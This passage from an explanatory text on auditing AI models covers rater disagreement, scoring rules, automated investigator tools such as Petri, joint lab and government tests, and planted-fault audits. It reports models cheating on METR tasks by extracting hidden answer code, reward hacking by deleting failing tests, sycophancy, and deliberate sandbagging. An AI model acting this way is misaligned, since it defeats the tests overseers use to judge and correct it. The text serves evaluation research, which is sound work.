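Kappa is so low because the two coders' choices overlapped about as much as they would have by chance. One coder marked 36 of the 100 pairs as redundant and the other marked 24. They had nine pairs in common, and random choices would have given about 0.36 × 0.24 × 100 ≈ 9. If the second coder had only been stricter, most of their 24 pairs would have been among the first coder's 36, but the first coder rejected 15 of them. An auditor can correct a difference in strictness by moving the threshold, but no threshold would have reconciled these two coders.

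The wording of the question affected the model judge just as much. Ikeda and Ishikawa tried three versions on the 15 most similar pairs of remarks. The judge accepted every pair when asked whether the two remarks shared an underlying theme, but only 6.7% when told to answer no whenever the subject matter differed. It accepted 40% with the version they adopted, which asked about the trait behind each remark.

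Their main result also changed with the reference. The judge's verdicts implied that Lita could have merged about 26% of its stored remarks. Correcting for the judge's errors raised the estimate to about 38% when the team used only the pairs on which the coders agreed, and to 52% or 63%, depending on the coder, when it relied on only one.

Both coders were authors, and the question is unusually ambiguous, so a kappa near zero is not typical. Raters should agree much more on questions about drug doses. But the case shows the risk of having only one person label each answer, since that person's labels would have looked orderly.

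### How much a scoring rule can change

Even raters who agree about what happened in every run need a rule for scoring it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, faced this problem when estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

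| Rule for detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and it lies far outside the interval around the lowest. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

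Leaving out the disputed runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits, so it was not a neutral choice. The best way to score disputed runs depends on the claim being made. A company that wants usable software should count a cheated solution as a failure, though this probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. A client worried about models breaking rules may care more about how often the model cheated than about its time horizon.

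The same choice comes up in ordinary audits. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives 400 answers, of which 100 decline to state a dose and 7 state too high a dose. The failure rate is 1.75% of all answers but 2.3% of those that state a dose, and the chain's limit is 2%. The chain's written claim covers all answers to parents who ask for a dose, so the lower figure applies. The assistant could then lower its failure rate by declining more often, so the auditor should report the number of refusals beside that rate.

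### From a draft rubric to a validated judge

An auditor can prevent many of these disputes by settling the rubric before collecting the main results. The rubric needs a definition of failure and rules for scoring refusals, answers that are cut off, and answers that state two different doses. Borderline examples also help. Ren and colleagues based their experts' guidelines on a list that paired each shortcut with a legitimate use of the same technique. For instance, trying out candidate answers is acceptable when that is the normal method and the check is conclusive, but it is a shortcut when the model remembers one answer and checks only that it fits.

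Two people should then label a pilot set without seeing each other's labels, the judge's verdict or the name of the model. If failures are rare, a random pilot set will contain too few of them. For example, 100 answers from an assistant with a 2% failure rate include about two failures. The auditor can add answers that a draft judge has flagged, as long as she doesn't estimate the failure rate directly from the enriched set. The two raters then go through each disagreement and revise the rubric. They need to test the new version on fresh answers because they have already discussed the old ones.

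The next step is to test the model judge, starting with its consistency. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) add typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to a judge's instructions to see how its scores change. They compare the judge with people only if it passes this check, which saves effort because a judge whose scores change because of a stray line break will not reliably match human opinion either.

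To compare the judges with people, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions. They used 180 to improve the judges' instructions and kept 120 for a single final test. The judges' agreement with the experts was 75.7% on the 180 solutions and 75.0% on the 120, so the team had not simply fitted the instructions to examples it had already seen.

An overall agreement rate doesn't show which way a judge errs. On the solutions with usable labels, the panel of three models missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. It still flagged 32.4% of solutions overall, close to the experts' 35.2%, because many of the errors cancelled out. When failures are rare, there are too few misses to offset the wrong flags. A judge that wrongly flags 17% of good answers would report a 17% failure rate for an assistant that never failed,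 so it couldn't be used to check a 2% limit.

People can correct such a judge's failure count by checking the answers it flagged and a random sample of those it passed. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 answers, and people confirm 100 of them as failures. They also read a random 1,000 of the other 9,700 and find 5 failures, which suggests about 49 among all 9,700. The corrected total is about 149 failures, or 1.5%, compared with 3% from the judge's flags alone. This estimate is rough because the random sample contained only five failures.

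Ren and colleagues had only one expert label each solution, and the same expert later reviewed the labels. The study therefore didn't measure how often two experts would have agreed, so we can't tell whether 75% is close to the best a judge could do. Having two people label even part of the set would have answered that.

The auditor should keep both raters' original labels after the raters have settled on a final label for each answer. In the report, she can then give four failure rates: one from each rater's labels, one counting only the answers both raters flagged, and one counting every answer either rater flagged. If all four are under the tolerance, the disagreement doesn't affect the verdict.

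### What the remaining disagreements mean

Some disagreements are mistakes, such as misreading millilitres as milligrams, and the rater will usually change the label once somebody points out the error. Other disagreements expose a fault in the test. Ren and colleagues' experts found that about 3% of the sampled problems were defective, with a wrong reference answer or conditions that no solution could meet. Two of these defects had led the judge to flag honest work.

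Raters may also lack the evidence they need. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) had five models judge from a final screenshot whether an AI agent had finished a task on a computer. The judges agreed less and were less accurate on the Windows and Linux tests than on the macOS tests. A screenshot may not show whether a setting changed in the background. Judges then have to guess, and another vote on the same screenshot would not supply the missing information. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement as a sign that a task is ambiguous or that the judges need more information.

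Raters can also have the same facts, understand the rubric and still disagree about what is acceptable. *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides safety ratings that let researchers compare the judgments of different demographic groups. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part of the dataset contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The 173 raters came from the United States and India, and each question received an average of about 72 responses.

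In one conversation, the user tells the chatbot that everything is fine, and it replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to say whether this reply was unsafe for any reason. One person might read it as considerate and another as a rejection of somebody who could be in distress, and it is hard to say what fact would prove either wrong.

Of the 36,400 overall ratings in the collection, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". These totals don't show how much people disagreed, because everyone might have rated the same third of the conversations unsafe. The auditor has to compare ratings of the same conversation, and she needs enough raters from each group to do so.

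Suppose 36 Americans and 36 Indians rate one answer, and 4 of the Americans and 18 of the Indians call it unsafe. Only 31% of all the raters object, so a majority vote records the answer as safe and hides the fact that half the Indian raters objected. With only three raters per answer, the auditor could not have detected the difference between the groups. If she chose the answer in advance, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but if she searches 990 conversations for gaps, she should expect some of those she finds to be due to chance.

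Groups of raters can score answers differently without having different values. Some raters may have misunderstood an idiom, or may know about a local danger that others don't. The auditor can ask raters for their reasons and have them rate a few answers again some weeks later. If a rater's labels change at random, averaging is reasonable. If two raters agree on the facts but keep their different labels, more training would only teach one of them to record the other's opinion.

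The leaflet settles nearly every case involving the pharmacy's dose limit, so Marsh and Ortega can treat most disagreements there as errors. The leaflet doesn't cover whether the assistant should reassure an anxious parent at night without suggesting a call to a doctor. If parents and pharmacists differ on that, the report should give the failure rate according to each group, because a single average would depend on how many of each the auditor happened to recruit.

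## Whether a second investigator would find the same thing

Marsh and Ortega could reach different verdicts even if they scored every transcript identically, because they collected different transcripts. Marsh worked from a fixed list of questions, which anyone can send again. Ortega chose each question after reading the previous answer, so his search is much harder to repeat.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same team uses the same method again, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when another team does the work. Marsh tested repeatability when she reran her 200 questions and counted 5 failures instead of 2.

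A second team can check the reproducibility of an open-ended investigation in two ways. Marsh can send the assistant one of Ortega's failing questions and see whether it fails again, which would confirm his finding. Or she can start from the pharmacy's claim, without seeing his transcripts, and see whether she finds the same failure. If she can confirm the failure but would never have found it herself, the failure is real and her own clean result is weaker evidence than she thought.

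### How Petri works

Petri, a leading tool for automating this kind of search, uses three language models. An investigator model invents a situation, the target model (the one under test) acts in it, and a judge model scores the transcript.

Each run starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. The investigator then writes the user's messages, the target's instructions and the results of any software tools the target tries to use, so the whole environment is simulated. After each reply, the investigator chooses its next move. It can normally roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. At the end, the judge scores how clearly the behaviour appeared, by default from 1 to 10.

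Two teams can both use Petri and still run quite different tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started with the 181 seed instructions supplied with Petri 2.0, removed 32 as unsuitable and drew a random 50 from the rest for one set of experiments. It turned off rollbacks and gave the investigator 30 turns. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, wrote their own seeds and allowed 60 turns.

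### One target, two investigators

Slater and colleagues wanted to know whether an investigator does better when it has extra material to work with. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as investigators, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets, which makes four pairs. All the tests concerned coding agents and covered three behaviours:

- harmful compliance, where the agent builds something harmful because the request looks like part of an ordinary task;
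- reward hacking, where it makes a project's checks report success without doing the work;
- sycophancy, where it endorses a faulty code change under pressure from the user.

The investigator received no extra material, a real codebase, or transcripts of the target's earlier attempts at a related benchmark. The team planned 20 runs for every combination of pair, behaviour and material. Three other models judged each run, and the team averaged their scores.

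| Average reward-hacking score (1–10) | Nothing extra | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol investigates DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol investigates Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok investigates DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok investigates Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

With nothing extra, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol investigated it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok did. The 95% intervals, 1.1 to 2.6 and 3.7 to 5.9, don't overlap. The target and the written brief were the same, so the difference came from how the investigators used the brief.

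The codebase lowered the scores in both pairs with Grok as investigator, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. Scores in the other two pairs were already near the bottom of the scale and could not fall much further. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have limited the investigator to a situation that gave the target less reason to cheat. Alternatively, the target may behave better when its surroundings look real.

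Scores rose in all four pairs when the investigators received benchmark transcripts along with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which describes tricks such as deleting a failing test. Most of the increase remained when the team supplied the abstract without any transcripts. The investigators seem to have benefited mainly from a better description of what to look for, rather than from seeing the target's weaknesses in its past behaviour.

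Even that benefit depended on the seed instructions. When the team repeated the experiment with five seed instructions from an earlier study of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, and the codebase lowered them in three of the four pairs. When the team scored the same runs with the earlier study's yes-or-no rubric, neither the transcripts nor the codebase had a statistically significant effect.

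Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. For sycophancy, with GPT-5.6 Sol investigating, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. DeepSeek therefore looked worse than Grok without the codebase and better with it, although chance could account for the difference with the codebase. The analysis of harmful compliance covers only two pairs, because OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from investigating unless it had the codebase.

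The judges agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75 depending on the behaviour. Differences in strictness probably don't explain the gap between the two investigators, since the same three judges scored both sets of runs. But the team did not check the judges' scores against human scores, so all three could be making the same mistake.

### Quoting a score from such a tool

A Petri score doesn't measure how often a model fails. An average of 4 could mean that every run scored 4, or that a third of the runs scored 10 and the rest scored 1. To get a failure rate, a client needs a rule for which transcripts count as failures. Even then, the rate describes situations that an investigator built to produce the behaviour.

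A low score can also mean that the investigation failed. In one of Slater and colleagues' runs, the investigator wrote its commands as ordinary text, so the software never carried them out. The judges had no audit to review, and the run received the lowest score. Anyone who looked only at the average would have counted the failed run as good behaviour by the target.

"Grok 4.5 scores 4.8 for reward hacking" is an incomplete result, because the same model scored from 1.3 to 9.1 in the main experiment. Anyone quoting the figure should also report the seed instruction, the investigator model, any extra material it was given, its number of turns, the judges and the number of runs. Slater and colleagues recommend piloting a study with several investigator models. If two target models swap ranks when the investigator changes, the auditor shouldn't publish a ranking based on either investigator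 alone.

### Two companies and six models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company also tested its own models for comparison, so two teams examined the same six models with different methods.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used an investigator model with 250 seed prompts. They call this set fairly arbitrary and say the absolute scores are "not meaningful", though they think clear differences between models usually reflect real differences in behaviour. With this investigator, OpenAI's o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's best models. The team then tried a second investigator, which chose its own topics and relied on short conversations, often a single exchange, rather than the long ones the first had held. In those tests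 o3 showed no advantage over the Claude models.

The set-up also favoured the models it was built for. Anthropic's software put tool commands in the text of the conversation instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly as a result. Bowman and colleagues think this complicates the results of their most complex tests but doesn't much affect those on misuse and sycophancy.

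OpenAI (2025) reported a similar problem with one of its own tests. Human testers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then gave the same prompts to Claude. Claude did very well, but a tester who had spent as long attacking Claude would have written different prompts, which might have exposed other weaknesses. In another test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader.

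Neither company claimed its figures were a precise comparison. Bowman and colleagues were uncertain about precision (how many of the problems they flagged matter in real use) and recall (how many of the real problems they found). The exercise helped find blind spots, but it couldn't measure reproducibility well because the two teams changed almost everything at once.

### Joint tests by government institutes

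Government institutes have come closer to a controlled comparison. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same school maths problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, their first results differed by more than 5 percentage points, even though the questions had fixed answers.

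The teams then compared their code and logs. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American team's 96.4% and the British team's 94.8%. A reader with only the original scores could have blamed chance or the model, and more runs by any one team would not have revealed the cause.

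On a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions. The British score was 73.3, plus or minus 0.4, and the American score was 82.7, plus or minus 0.3. The American team had put more work into its instructions and had the model reason step by step. Each margin covers the error within one team's method, so neither shows that another competent team's score would differ by more than nine points.

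Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* describes the network's second exercise, run in February 2025, in which members translated questions into ten languages and checked how well automated graders performed. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which covered AI agents. In its cybersecurity part, British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models 119 hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect. Raising the temperature reduced one model's success, and doubling the limit on how much text the agent could process produced almost no extra successes.

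These results look much more consistent than Petri's, perhaps because the hacking exercises were fixed in advance, so no investigator had to invent the situation. But the teams tried few variations, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* acknowledges that the study had limited statistical power.

Running the same test twice can also reproduce its faults. The models ran into bugs in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A second team using the same machines would have run into the same bugs and might have taken the matching results as confirmation.

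The third exercise also covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests, and other countries translated tasks and scored the answers in their own languages. Human scorers disagreed with the two model judges on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and language. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later tested for data leaks together and note that people and automated judges may differ because they assess a task and its context differently.

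In a joint test, the American and British AI safety institutes examined OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, but NIST, the US standards agency, says they ran "separate but complementary tests". Dividing the work this way lets the teams test more, but it doesn't show whether either team would have found what the other did.

### Planting faults to measure detection

Two teams that agree may both have missed the same fault, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right. Auditors can measure how often a method finds faults only by testing it on models whose faults are already known.

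Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models as audit targets. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and extra training to stop it confessing. An investigator model examined each target 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

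The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Giving the investigator transcripts from earlier Petri investigations instead lowered the rate slightly, to 30.9%.

These averages hide large differences between faults. The investigator found the "Animal Welfare" fault in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 of 64 with the Petri transcripts as well. For "Defer To Users", adding the transcripts raised successes from 17 to 41. An auditor looking for "Defer To Users" with chat alone would find it about 27% of the time, however good her average across faults was.

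At that rate, a single method isn't very repeatable either. If each run has a 27% chance of finding the fault, two runs will disagree about 39% of the time (2 × 0.27 × 0.73). Both will miss it about 53% of the time, and a reader could mistake that agreement for evidence that the model has no fault.

The way a model acquired its fault also affected detection. The best tool worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations. Faults that arise by accident may be easier or harder to find than either kind, so the detection rate for planted faults is only a rough guide to the rate for accidental ones.

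The investigator in AuditBench also knew that every target had a fault. A real auditor doesn't know whether a model has one, and she can raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested for both missed faults and false alarms. They adapted the format of an earlier blind exercise, in which Marks and colleagues had investigators examine a model with a hidden objective, and added harmless models designed to look suspicious.

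One team prepared five models. Some were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on certain tests to hide their ability. The others performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity.

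The second team classified one model out of five correctly. It missed a sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones. It then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability and exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed, but also improved some harmless models. The team finished with two out of five correct, while tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average.

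The first team deliberately made this test hard by training its models to defeat the second. Taylor and colleagues also warn that one team of investigators and ten models, including those in a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, the investigators were specialists with weeks of combined working time and far more access than most outside auditors get.

### What "nothing found" is worth

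Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain kind of fault, then searches and finds nothing. If her method never raises a false alarm and detects such a fault with probability *d*, the chance that the fault is there after all is

0.2 × (1 − *d*) / (0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8).

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 35.5% | 14% |
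| 58% | 10% |
| 90% | 2% |

At AuditBench's chat-only detection rate, a clean search lowers the estimated risk from 20% to 14%, which would hardly justify a certificate. At a 90% detection rate, the same result would be strong evidence. An auditor who doesn't know her detection rate can't tell which row applies to her search. The initial 20% is also a judgment, and another auditor might start from 5% or 50%.

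### A protocol for two teams

The pharmacy chain could use these ideas to check Marsh and Ortega's next investigation. Hale, who is on neither team, first prepares test copies of the assistant. She gives some a fault of the kind that worries the chain, such as doubling the dose when a parent states the child's weight in pounds. She gives others harmless oddities but no dosing fault. Before handing the copies over, she confirms that each planted fault appears when she triggers it, because the teams can't find a fault she failed to plant.

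Hale needs a fair number of copies. If a team finds 8 of 10 planted faults, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Finding 32 of 40 narrows the interval to about 64% to 91%. She should report the rate separately for each kind of fault and count the false alarms on the clean copies.

Each team then writes a search plan before it sees the real assistant. The plan lists the situations to explore, the investigator models and their instructions, the time available, the rule for stopping and what will count as a finding. The government institutes reached a similar conclusion after their first exercise, when they discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. The plan should leave room to follow an unexpected lead, provided the team records the change. Each team should use the same plan on Hale's copies as on the real assistant,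 because a detection rate measured over 40 hours doesn't apply to a four-hour search.

The teams share nothing until both have submitted their findings. They should preferably use different investigator models, since two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. Each team logs everything it tries, including failed approaches, crashed runs and requests that the investigator model refused to make. Without this log, a reader can't tell whether a team tested a situation and found no fault or never tested it.

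Finally, the teams exchange transcripts and rerun each other's findings several times. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose Marsh finds 12 faults in the real assistant and Ortega finds 10, with 6 on both lists. Ortega found half of Marsh's faults. If he also found half of all the faults there are, the total is about 20. Together they found 16, so they missed about four.

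This estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious faults, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. More than four faults therefore probably remain, and they are likely to be the hardest to find.

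## Adding up the uncertainty and deciding pass or fail

A measured failure rate depends on which questions the auditor drew, how the model happened to answer them and who scored the answers. The auditor has to combine these three sources of uncertainty into one margin of error before comparing the rate with the tolerance. Researchers who study exams have had a method for this since the 1970s.

### Variance components

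Suppose a student gets 62% on an essay exam. She might have got 70% with other questions, or 55% from a stricter marker. In 1972, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published a way to separate such effects. They called it generalizability theory because it estimates how well a score would hold for other questions and markers. Robert Brennan's 2001 book, *Generalizability Theory*, is another standard reference.

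The theory uses variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variances of independent sources add up to the total variance, and each source's contribution is called a variance component. If the standard deviation of a failure rate is 3 points from the choice of questions and 4 points from the choice of judge, the total variance is 9 + 16 = 25. The combined standard deviation is the square root of that, which is 5 points rather than 7.

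To estimate the components, an auditor runs a pilot in which the model answers each question at least twice and every judge scores every answer. She can then compare like with like:

- If two answers to the same question get different scores from the same judge, the difference comes from the runs.
- If some questions fail much more often than others, by more than chance between runs would explain, the difference comes from the questions.
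- If one judge flags more of the same answers than another, the difference comes from the judges.

This pilot is a G-study in generalizability theory. The auditor then uses the components in a D-study (D for decision) to predict the error of any larger audit she might run.

### Why more questions cannot correct a judge

For an audit with *n* items, *m* runs of each item and *k* judges who all score every answer, the variance of the measured failure rate is roughly

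V(items) / *n* + V(runs) / (*n* × *m*) + V(judges) / *k*.

The square root of this sum is the standard error, from which the auditor calculates her margin.

The last term does not depend on the number of questions. Random errors on individual questions tend to cancel out over many questions, but a judge strict enough to flag an extra 1% of answers will do so whether there are 100 questions or 100,000. Only using other judges, or comparing the results with reliable human labels, can reduce that error.

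Fuller versions of the formula include interactions. For example, one judge may be strict about medical answers and lenient about legal ones, while another does the reverse. The auditor divides the interaction component by *n* × *k*, so adding either items or judges reduces it.

The judge term belongs in the sum if the verdict should hold for other competent judges. If a contract instead defined a failure as whatever one named judge model flags, the term would disappear. The verdict would then describe only how that model classifies the answers, which is probably not what customers want to know.

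### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

The item term raises a similar choice. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

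The estimate can be the same whether the auditor cares only about the questions in her test or uses them to stand for thousands of others, but the margin of error differs. In the first case, the margin includes only the variation between runs and judges, because every question she cares about is in the test. In the second, it also includes the variation between questions, because she might have drawn an easier or harder set. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy (the first case) but not in generalized accuracy (the second).

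An audit of a public product nearly always needs the wider quantity, which covers questions beyond the auditor's own, because customers will ask those too. The item term accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, not for error from drawing them from the wrong population.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each language model. This method gave narrower margins of error than simple averages but required more assumptions about the data.

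Measuring how much scores vary between questions, and how much answers to the same question vary between runs, also helps an auditor decide whether to spend money on more questions or more runs. On two sets of reasoning problems, a group of models scored about 83% on average. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but their scores varied a lot between questions. On problems about whether an argument is logically valid, scores varied less between questions and answers to the same question varied more. More questions would therefore help most with the table problems, while repeated runs would be more useful for the logic problems.

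### How much the judges contribute

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applies generalizability theory to tests scored by language models. He calls the combined uncertainty "total evaluation error", after a similar idea in survey research.

His safety example uses AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models' answers are safe in 12 categories such as violent crime and self-harm. He took 36 prompts, collected answers from four models and dropped three refusals, which left 141 answers. Three judge models rated them. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed mostly on borderline cases.

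| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between the judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |

The three terms that involve judges add up to 73%. The figure stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of the three judges, so a single eccentric judge doesn't explain it. Asking the same judge again would have reduced the uncertainty very little, because chance variation between repeated scores made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

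The usual calculation divides the spread of the scores by the square root of their number and ignores all the judge terms. In the safety example and another on political ideology, it made the standard errors 53–70% too small, so the correct margins were about two to three times as wide.

More data can make the problem worse. Messing took samples from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and had language models score the same answers. A 95% interval should contain the right value 95% of the time. With one judge and one set of instructions, the usual interval did reasonably well at 100 comparisons, but by 2,000 it contained the right value only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around that one judge's scores. Messing defined the right value as the average over all his judges and instructions, so this test shows how far one judge can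 be from a panel, not how far either is from the truth.

For the safety test, he projected that three judges with three versions of their instructions would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. Using five versions and repeating every score eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original setup and cut the error by only another 5%.

These shares don't carry over to other audits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, differences between questions were the main source of variance, so adding more questions was the right choice. The wording of the instructions explained only 2.7% of the variance. But Messing had excluded a fifth version of the instructions that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, which caused many replies to be cut off. If he had included it and counted those replies as wrong, the share due to wording would have been 70%. An auditor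 should therefore run their own pilot and read some transcripts before trusting its numbers.

MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work. His findings are unfavourable to benchmarks scored by a single judge, though MLCommons had already used several judges for the version he studied.

### The ceiling with a single judge

Some audits compare systems instead of checking one against a limit, such as when a buyer wants to know which of two assistants is safer. If the same judge scores both, the judge's overall strictness cancels out, but any tendency to favour one system remains. For example, a judge who likes long answers will favour the assistant that writes at length, and testing more questions won't remove that bias.

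Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measures what this does to reliability. Here reliability is the share of the variation in systems' average scores that comes from real differences between the systems, from 0 to 1. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, it approaches

V(systems) / (V(systems) + V(judge favouring particular systems)).

If the systems' real variance is 3 and the judge's favouritism adds 2, the reliability can't exceed 3/5, or 0.6.

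Anand collected about 350,000 scores for 42 systems, made by giving each of 14 models three different sets of instructions. On questions from MT-Bench, a well-known test of chat assistants, the ceiling was 0.600 with all nine of his judges. It rose to 0.798 with only the six current models as judges. The other three were a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge on the panel, all added to study how judges differ.

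Researchers often use 0.8 as the minimum acceptable reliability. With 30 questions, Anand would have needed 25 judges from the wider group to reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, but only five if the judges were all current models. On the three other sets of questions, one current model could be enough. A reported reliability of 0.8 therefore means little unless the evaluator also states which judges she would have accepted.

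The scoring instructions also affected the ceiling. On matched material, it rose from 0.623 to 0.798 with no extra judges when Anand replaced his general 0–5 scale with MT-Bench's instructions, 1–10 scale and model answers.

The ceiling rose nearly to its maximum of 1 when he had the judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. It was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. This estimate is based on only 11 systems, but even the bottom of the interval is above every ceiling he measured for MT-Bench.

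When a judge chooses between two answers, their order is another source of error. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points, so order alone could produce an improvement of typical size. Judges should see each pair in both orders, and the auditor should average the two results.

Pairwise comparison doesn't replace a test against a fixed limit. If one assistant gives dangerous advice in 10% of answers and another in 20%, a judge may reliably prefer the first, but both would fail a 5% limit. When the test is against a limit, the judge's overall strictness matters again, and the auditor has to include it in the uncertainty.

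### One audit worked through

In a hypothetical example, an insurer claims that fewer than 5% of its chat assistant's answers misstate what a policy covers. It hires an auditor, Marsh, who draws 500 prompts at random from customers' past questions and runs each one twice. Of the 1,000 answers, 3% misstate the coverage.

She uses the two runs to estimate a variance of 0.0145 between prompts and 0.0145 between runs. The between-run variance corresponds to about 3% of prompts failing on one run and passing on the other. The two variances add up to 0.029, the total variance for a failure rate of 3% (0.03 × 0.97).

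For the judges, she uses a pilot in which three models scored the same answers. They flagged 1.8%, 3.0% and 4.2% of them, a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, or 0.012.

If she ignores the judges, the variance of her failure rate is

0.0145/500 + 0.0145/1,000 = 0.0000435.

The standard error is the square root, 0.0066. To get an upper bound that would be too low in only 5% of audits, she adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured rate: 3% + 1.645 × 0.66% = 4.1%. The upper bound is below the 5% limit, so the assistant passes.

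Using a single judge adds 0.012² = 0.000144 to the variance, more than three times the amount from the prompts and runs together. This raises the standard error to 0.0137 and the upper bound to 5.3%, so the assistant now fails even though its answers haven't changed.

| Audit, each prompt run twice | Standard error | Upper bound | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, judge ignored | 0.66 points | 4.1% | Pass |
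| 500 prompts, one judge | 1.37 points | 5.3% | Fail |
| 1,000 prompts, one judge | 1.29 points | 5.1% | Fail |
| 500 prompts, three judges | 0.96 points | 4.6% | Pass |

The last two rows assume that the measured rate stays at 3%, which a real audit would have to check. Doubling the number of prompts barely lowers the bound. With one judge, Marsh would need about 5,700 prompts to pass, and if the judge standard deviation were 1.22 points instead of 1.2, no number of prompts would be enough. Keeping the original 500 prompts and adding a second judge lowers the bound to 4.8%.

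Judge error matters more when the tolerance is lower. The pharmacy's limit is 2%, and a single judge with the same spread would add nearly 2 percentage points to the measured failure rate before Marsh counted any other error. She could therefore pass the assistant only if she found almost no failures.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The result depends on several assumptions, and some are more doubtful than others.

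The judge figure is probably the weakest, because it estimates a spread from only three judges. With a sample standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 7.5 points. If the true value were 2 points, the upper bound with three judges would be 5.2%, and the assistant would fail. Marsh can improve the estimate by piloting more judges or using experience from similar audits.

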